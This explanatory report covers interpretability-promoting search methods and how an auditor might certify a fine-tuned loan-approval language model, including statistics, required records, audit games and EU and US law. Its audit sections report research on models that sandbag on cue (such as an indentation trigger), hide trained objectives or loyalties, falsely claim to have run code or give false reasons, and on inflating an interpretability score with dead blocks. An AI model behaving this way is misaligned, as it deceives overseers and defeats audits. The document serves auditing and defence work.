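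The table shows how many training steps the networks needed to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. Each kind had eight runs, all with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and is known to speed up grokking. An attention link lets one attention head read from one position in the problem.

| What the organiser had to rebuild | Median steps | Successful runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
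| No organiser | 98,000 | 8 | 1 |
| One neuron across many problems | 48,000 | 7 | 2.0 |
| A layer of neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 8 | 3.2 |
| One attention link across many problems | 8,000 | 8 | 12.25 |
| A layer's attention links on one problem | 13,000 | 8 | 7.5 |
| The same links, with an untrained organiser | 33,000 | 8 | 3.0 |

The best version needed about one-twelfth as many steps at the median. The reduction in computation is smaller because training and running the organiser also takes computation.

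These transformers learned faster, but nobody tested whether people could explain them more accurately or more quickly than ordinary ones. The version that works on individual neurons, as in the Picbreeder pictures, only halved the number of steps, while the 12-fold gain came from attention. An organiser with fixed random weights still tripled the speed in one setting, so part of the benefit comes from forcing activity through a narrow bottleneck and doesn't depend on the organiser having learned what regular patterns look like.

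The per-neuron version also needs a fixed place for every possible input, so it won't work for ordinary text. The layer version avoids this problem, but Sheppard and colleagues have tried it only on small networks. For now, a buyer could reasonably ask for an organiser as an experiment, but not as a guarantee of readability.

### A price on connections

Penalizing a network for its connections is an older and simpler kind of pressure. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Each network had to detect whether both sides contained a pattern that counted as an object. An engineer would probably build one part for each side and then combine their outputs.

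Fifty searches selected networks only for correct answers. Another 50 also favoured short connections, measured by the sum of their squared lengths. This goal affected selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy still mattered more. The table compares the results after 25,000 generations.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
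| Searches that separated left from right | 0% | 56% |
| Searches with one neuron that solved each side | 0% | 39% |

The score Q is the share of connections that stay inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For example, suppose six neurons form two triangles joined by a single connection, and each triangle is a module. Six of the seven connections, or 0.86, are inside a triangle. If the connections were random but each neuron kept its number of connections, the expected share would be about 0.5, so Q is about 0.36.

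Penalizing connections worked because the accurate networks with the lowest penalty were modular. Non-modular networks could also be perfectly accurate, so selecting only for accuracy didn't eliminate them. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy here, perhaps because smaller networks have fewer weights to get right.

The modular networks also adapted faster. When the question changed from whether both sides contained an object to whether either side did, they needed a median of 3 generations to answer perfectly, compared with 65 for the others. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, in which small modules form parts of larger ones. Without the cost, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

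Modules make a network easier to understand only if someone can say what each one does, and Q measures only how the network is wired. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that can't be divided into subtasks, because the answer depends on how many of the eight pixels are black. The connection cost still raised Q, although the modules couldn't correspond to separate subtasks. Even on the divisible task, 44% of the searches failed to separate left from right.

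A connection cost could even make some neurons harder to read, because the network may need fewer connections if two jobs share a neuron than if each has its own. An auditor should therefore test modules by ablation. In the eight-pixel network, disabling the left module should spoil judgements about the left side and leave those about the right intact.

Modularity also doesn't ensure that a model bases its decisions on acceptable factors. A modular loan model could have one module for the applicant's debts and another for the price of their phone. An auditor would find the phone module more easily than in a non-modular model, but selecting for modularity wouldn't stop the search from including it.

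### A price on program length

When a search produces code, it can charge for every statement. The usual form is

adjusted score = performance − λ · number of statements.

Suppose λ is 0.1 percentage points per statement. A program with 12 statements and 80.5% accuracy scores 79.3, while one with six statements and 80.0% accuracy scores 79.4. The search selects the shorter program, even though it is half a percentage point less accurate. Setting λ means deciding how much accuracy to give up for each statement saved, and whoever sets it should document that decision.

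A length penalty discourages dead code, but software can often remove dead code from a finished program without reducing accuracy. Penalising it during the search could also block improvements that need several steps, which is why the search behind Lion left dead code in. A buyer whose main aim is to remove dead code may do better to search without the penalty and simplify the best program afterwards.

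Short code can also be obscure or wrong. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but fails at n = 40. A program that checks each candidate for divisors other than 1 and itself is longer, but a reader can see why it always returns a prime. If the search tested only n from 0 to 39, a length penalty would favour the formula.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the most compressed network that draws a skull might have no separate controls for winking an eye or opening the jaw, because one fixed image doesn't need them. UFR keeps these controls separate, which can take more space. A length penalty therefore measures how much there is to read, but not whether the parts correspond to ideas a person would recognise.

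### Scoring architectures for interpretability

An architecture search can score interpretability directly if it is expressed as a number. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) describes a system called XNAS that does this for image classifiers. Its score, "introspectability", measures how differently a network's neurons respond to different classes, such as cats and lorries.

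To calculate it, they average each neuron's activity over all the images in a class, which gives one list of numbers per class. They then compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each pair of lists and average over all pairs. If two neurons average 3 and 1 for cats but 1 and 3 for lorries, the cosine similarity is 6/10 and the distance is 0.4.

XNAS evolves network layouts in a space of 15,625 encodings and trains each candidate by gradient descent. It favours networks that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and introspectability, and keeps a range of trade-offs between the two. The table compares it with a search that selected only for accuracy. For the harder dataset, ImageNet-16-120, the introspectability score gave more weight to differences between classes with related meanings.

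| Dataset | Search goal | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Best introspectability | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

The best accuracy hardly changed, but the most accurate network was not the most introspectable one. Accurate networks tended to use more convolutions, while introspectable ones used more pooling, which averages neighbouring values and discards detail. A buyer still has to choose a balance between accuracy and introspectability, and should ask for both scores for the particular network on offer.

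Carmichael and colleagues tested whether the score was useful by mislabeling 20% of the images and checking how well software could find those images from the networks' internal activity. The software found more of the mislabeled images with the high-scoring networks. This helps someone cleaning a dataset, but the tests were automated, so they don't show that people understood those networks better.

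Some networks had high introspectability scores even though their predictions were no better than guessing. Carmichael and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could inflate the score by adding useless blocks after the final layer and then cancelling their output.

In the example of cats and lorries, suppose a designer adds two neurons that repeat the network's decision. One averages 10 for cats and 0 for lorries, and the other does the reverse. The network then multiplies both by zero, so they have no effect on its output. The distance between the classes rises from 0.4 to about 0.95, but the network's predictions and how it reaches them stay the same. A search that can add such blocks might find this trick by itself, since it selects only for a higher score.

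Even a genuine high score would reveal little about how a loan model makes decisions. It would mean that approved and rejected applicants activate different neurons, which could be true whether the model relies on applicants' debts or on the prices of their phones.

Another approach is to fix the form of the explanation and search for the most accurate network that can supply it. *Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks* (Li and King, 2023) does this for classifiers that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are patches taken from training images. The explanation for an answer might be that a bird's wing resembles that of a known clay-coloured sparrow. Earlier versions took the rest of the network from standard models, but Li and King searched for a layout designed to work with the prototypes.

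| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6, no built-in explanation | 98.0% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| EfficientNet-B6 with prototypes | 95.9% | 74.9% | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Searched layout with prototypes | 97.1% | 75.1% | 82.4% | 91.2% |

Li and King describe the result as on par with unexplained models. That is fair for three of the datasets, where the accuracy gap is 0.9 to 1.9 points, but on CIFAR-100 the gap is 12.1 points. The search recovered much of the accuracy lost by using prototypes on birds and cars, but almost none on CIFAR-100.

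The explanation is also only partial. A person sees two similar wings, but an unexplained network computes how similar they are. It might be comparing the colour of the wings or the leaves behind them. A simple test would be to change the background but not the wing.

### Whether people understand the result

The scores for regularity, modules, length and introspectability are proxies for whether a person can work out what the model does, which is harder to measure. Studies with people show that even visible simplicity is an imperfect proxy. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people use models that predicted flat prices. Participants were better at predicting the output of a model with few inputs when they could see how it worked. But seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing some of its large mistakes,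 possibly because they had too much information to take in.

Readable models can still help experts who know the subject. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that people can read as a set of graphs. In the model, asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, probably because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. Using the model to decide who needed a bed could therefore have been dangerous. The graph made the pattern easy to see, but recognising it as a problem took medical knowledge.

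A buyer can test readability by ordering two models trained on the same data, one with the extra pressure to be readable and one without. Engineers would plant the same fault in both, such as a dependence on phone prices, and ask a separate group of analysts to find it in each. If 14 of 20 analysts find it in the model built for readability and 8 of 20 find it in the ordinary one, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15. That would be encouraging but not conclusive, and repeating the test with a different kind of fault would be a useful check.

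The search must not use this test as part of its score, because it could then favour models in which the planted faults are easy to find but other faults are not. The buyer should also compare the two models' accuracy on new applicants to see how much accuracy was lost for any gain in readability.

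## Deciding what an audit can certify

Suppose a lender fine-tunes an open-weight language model on its own loan records, uses it to approve or reject applicants, and hires an outside auditor to certify it. The auditor can make findings about the model's behaviour on tested cases, the process that produced it, and its internal mechanism. Each kind of finding needs different evidence, and a certificate that mixes them can cover claims that nobody has checked.

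A behavioural finding might be that the model's decisions on 3,000 applications stayed the same when the auditor changed only each applicant's district. A process finding might be that the model's weights were derived from the named parent model and that the fine-tuning records contained no phone prices. A mechanism finding might be that one feature represents the applicant's district and that disabling it changes certain decisions.

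Process findings can cover applicants nobody tested. If the lender's software never passes the phone price to the model, no decision can depend directly on that field. But the model might infer similar information from the shop where the applicant bought the phone, so the auditor still needs tests.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Let p be the share of applications on which the model fails. If the auditor tests n applications drawn independently at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 3,000 tests,

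(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the auditor can put the failure rate below about 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Even with no failures in testing, a lender could have up to 200 failures a year across 200,000 applications.

The limit holds only for the population the auditor sampled. If 2% of applications come from one district, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 from that district. If those 60 tests show no failures, the auditor can conclude only that the district's failure rate is below 4.9%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need to test 3,000 applications from the district and find no failures.

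The tests also have to be independent. Rewording each of 100 applications thirty times may add little information to the 100 originals, which alone would give a limit of 3%. For example, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an AI system audited 24 flawed medical models three times each. The three runs on each model always agreed about whether the flaw was there, so the confidence interval had to be based on 24 results instead of 72.

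Random tests rarely find rare triggers. If a phrase that forces an approval appears in one application in a million, a set of 3,000 random tests has a 99.7% chance of missing it. Someone who knows the phrase can use it whenever they like, however rare it is in ordinary applications.

Further fine-tuning voids the result, because the calculation applies to one fixed set of weights. Barez and colleagues make the same point about models that keep learning after release, since an evaluation describes an earlier version than the one now running. The auditor should record the prompt, the approval threshold and a hash of the weights file, which is a short code that changes if any weight does. The hash alone is not enough because changing the prompt or threshold can alter decisions without touching the weights. If the lender retrains the model after a failed test, the auditor needs fresh cases, since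 the lender could otherwise keep adjusting the model until it passed the old ones.

### Which records to demand

Auditors can make behavioural findings about any model they can query. Whether they can make other findings depends on how the developer made the model and which records survive.

| Way of making the model | Attainable process finding | Attainable mechanism finding | Records to demand |
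|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Which parent it has and what data the developer added | Part of what changed from the parent | Exact parent version, fine-tuning data, settings, copies saved during training |
| Merging or distillation | The parents of a merge; a distilled model's teacher, if the records name it | Differences from any parent whose weights are available | Merge proportions, teacher model, the teacher's prompts and answers |
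| Evolving a network | What the search rewarded | Nearly complete for a few neurons, partial for large networks | Fitness function and its earlier versions, simulator settings, search log, rejected candidates |
| Evolving a program | What the search rewarded and which inputs it tried | Often complete once simplified | Evaluator, original program, search log, rejected candidates |
| AI-designed architecture | How many designs it beat, and on what score | Which components matter, but not what the trained weights do | Final code, search log, each part of the score, repeated runs, rejected designs |

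Knowing how many candidates were rejected helps an auditor judge how much of a good result may be due to luck. Suppose the lender made 40 fine-tuned versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tested each on 300 cases. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. If the results are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one version does so. An auditor who sees only that successful test would put the version's failure rate below 1%, although its true rate is 1%.

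Records can be wrong, so the auditor should test them where possible. A weight test can confirm which parent model the lender used. If the lender used LoRA, which adjusts only a small fraction of the numbers in the model, the auditor may be able to repeat the fine-tuning from the recorded data and settings and see whether the new copy makes the same decisions. Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't check how the parent itself was trained. Companies that release open weights rarely release all the training data, so the lender usually has no complete record of it to give the auditor.

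### How well auditors find planted problems

To learn how often audits miss something, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early competition of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to get high scores from reward models by exploiting 52 biases it had learned to attribute to them. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found this hidden objective, while a fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Kocher and colleagues note that tens of researcher-hours did not guarantee success. Because the successful teams all had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

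Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, proved harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, and the only model they judged fit for release, Cedar, was one of the two sandbaggers.

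The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. A single worked example of a task was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on it. This exposed Cedar, but the team ran out of time to try it on the task where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. Training also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

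Oak held back on hacking challenges when its tool description used the usual four-space indentation, but performed at full capability when the indentation was two spaces. A loan model might likewise treat applicants fairly only when their files were laid out like a regulator's test set. Test applications should therefore look exactly like real ones.

The game's rules barred the auditors from working out which models the five came from and comparing the five with them. The loan model's auditor can make that comparison, so the results may be too pessimistic for that case. Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees because the game involved ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of auditors.

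Larger benchmarks use AI agents as auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
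|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Control over the start of each answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
| Steering of the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence, but the agent ignored or misread it.

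Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds 58% of these behaviours and never raises a false alarm. A model with a clean report still has about a 4.5% chance of having a hidden behaviour. A newer agent would probably find more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but auditors would need to measure its success rate before they could calculate the chance that it had missed something.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied models closer to the lender's. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used one to four of ten named fields. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the agent was right 75.0% of the time. Adding a gradient-based method, which estimates how strongly each field affects the answer, raised this to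 79.7%. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. When the rule used four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing.

The gradient method was more useful for finding which fields mattered, scoring 78.4% on a measure that combines missed fields and false alarms, compared with 61.6% for the decisions alone. When Zhong and colleagues trained the models to give their real reasons, the models' explanations raised the agent's accuracy to 81.8%. When they trained the models to give false reasons, accuracy fell to 73.1%, below the result with no explanations. The loan model's account of its decisions therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

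Auditors do better when they can choose their own queries and know what kind of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang trained models to predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 patient details, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models for predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

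These flaws were large enough that a typical one would turn a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%. The instructions also listed the three kinds of problem, and a simple program written to look for them found all 24. Of the problems GPT-6 Astra reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. Even on models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs produced at least one report of a problem. A lender could use such an agent to suggest possible problems, as long as a program then tests each one on the model.

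Fine-tuning can also test for a suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model on open examples of the behaviour, but adjust only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily. One Qwen model was known to sometimes produce false claims that it had run code. With 5% of its trainable weights adjusted, it reached 64% of the level produced by full training. For two behaviours it wasn't known to have, the figure was zero.

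The loan model's auditor could use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but would still have to guess the behaviour itself. The auditor would train copies of the model and its parent to reject applicants from a district where they suspect bias, then compare how fast the copies learned. Since the lender's model may learn any lending habit faster than its parent, the auditor should repeat the test with a district where nobody suspects bias. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

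*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success rates on planted problems may not carry over to problems that arise by accident. How researchers plant a behaviour also affects the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool can therefore do badly on a benchmark partly because the training that planted the quirks damaged the test models.

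### How much access an auditor needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the model, because this gives direct evidence about the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need the model's weights, permission to fine-tune it, and information about how the developer built it.

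The competitions support giving auditors more than query access, mainly so they can train copies of the models and read the records. Looking inside the models has helped less. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, so the auditors relied little on them and identified Cedar only after training it. When Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks, its descriptions of them were hardly more accurate than those it made from queries alone.

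The lender has little reason to withhold the weights, since anyone can download the parent model. The lender's secrets are in the loan records and the changes made by fine-tuning, and the auditor can examine both on the lender's computers.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check their training data, allow for human oversight and keep technical documentation. The documentation must cover any pre-trained model they used and how they modified it, what the system optimises for, and the reasons for the main design choices. This includes the loan model's parent, and for other models it would include a search's fitness function or an AI agent's reason for choosing a layout.

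These duties are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other standalone high-risk systems but left them otherwise unchanged. Parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the delay has only provided more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). Even after 2027, the Act will let developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so it won't by itself give an outside auditor access.

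The lender can't leave all of this to the parent's developer. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system, or uses it for a high-risk purpose, takes on the developer's duties, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). A substantial modification also requires a new assessment, which Ciaperoni and colleagues read as a duty to produce evidence of what changed. Ordinary retraining may not count as substantial if the developer planned for it in the original assessment, so the legal approval can remain valid even after a technical result no longer applies to the retrained model.

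Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They require the parent model's developer to publish a summary of the model's training data, even if the model is open source. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies such a model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations.

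Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning seven billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/8,000 of that threshold. The lender would be responsible for its credit-scoring system but not for the general-purpose model underneath.

Applicants in the EU already have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different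 data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, it is unclear whether applicants can use it yet, but their right under the GDPR does not depend on this.

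In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, or tell applicants how to request them. Under the official commentary, a lender can't just say that the applicant didn't reach the required score. It must give the factors it actually used, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. One example in the commentary is the age of the applicant's car. The rules have no exemption for models that are hard to explain.

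Suppose the loan model behaves like the two-neuron example, which added a small amount of risk for debts and a large amount for a cheap phone. The model rejects anyone with a risk above 0.5. An applicant whose debts are 50% of income and whose phone cost $200 has a risk of 1.1, of which the phone contributes 1.0. A notice that gave the debts as the reason would be false, because the model would reject the same person with no debts. It would have approved the applicant if the phone had cost $260 or more. The US notice should therefore name the phone, and the $260 figure is the kind of information the EU court had in mind.

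The lender can work this out for each applicant by changing the inputs and querying the model. Neither set of rules requires the lender to trace a circuit. But the reasons must be accurate, and when inputs interact, different ranking methods can put different reasons first. The auditor should sample refusal notices, change the factor given in each, and count how often the decision changes.

### Whether testing is enough

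In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models. He argued that carefully tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation, since doctors already use many treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. The benchmark results give this argument some support, because tests and records have caught many planted problems, while methods that look inside models have often added little.

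Lending differs from medicine because the lender doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so ordinary performance figures can't show how many good applicants it turned away. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects and track their repayments. This would cost money but would directly measure how often the model rejects people who would have repaid. Without such a sample, the auditor can test whether decisions are consistent, but not whether the rejections are right.

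Barez and colleagues say an account of a model's mechanism is most needed to find hidden intentions, verify that the model lacks some ability, or give guarantees beyond the tested cases. The loan auditor would need such an account to certify that no secret phrase forces an approval. But Barez and colleagues also accept that these accounts are often incomplete and don't guarantee control over the model. An audit may therefore need an account that no current method can supply. The auditor should then leave the claim off the certificate, and the lender should limit the possible damage, for instance by having staff review large loans.

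In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin proposed avoiding the problem by choosing a model that people can read. Liu and Yang's stroke models show why this is worth trying. Their two more readable kinds of model ranked a patient with the bad outcome above one without it 79.4% of the time. Their neural networks did so 78.9% of the time for one outcome and 79.1% for the other. A language model may have an advantage when applications contain a lot of free text. When they are tables of numbers, the lender should first show that its model beats a readable one on the same applicants. If it doesn't, there is no good reason to use a model that is harder to audit.

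### A certificate for the loan model

If the lender does keep its language model, the auditor could sign a certificate along these lines:

- It covers one weights file, identified by its hash, together with a particular prompt and approval threshold.
- The auditor drew 3,000 applications at random from those the lender received in 2026. Changing only the district never changed the decision. For applications from the same population, the rate of such changes is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.
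- A weight test confirmed the parent. The fine-tuning records contained no phone prices. The parent's own training data were not available.
- The auditor spent 80 hours looking for hidden triggers and found none. The same methods found 11 of 20 triggers that a colleague had planted in copies of the model.
- The auditor makes no claim about how the model reaches its decisions.
- The certificate lapses if the lender changes the weights, the prompt or the threshold, or starts lending to a different kind of customer.
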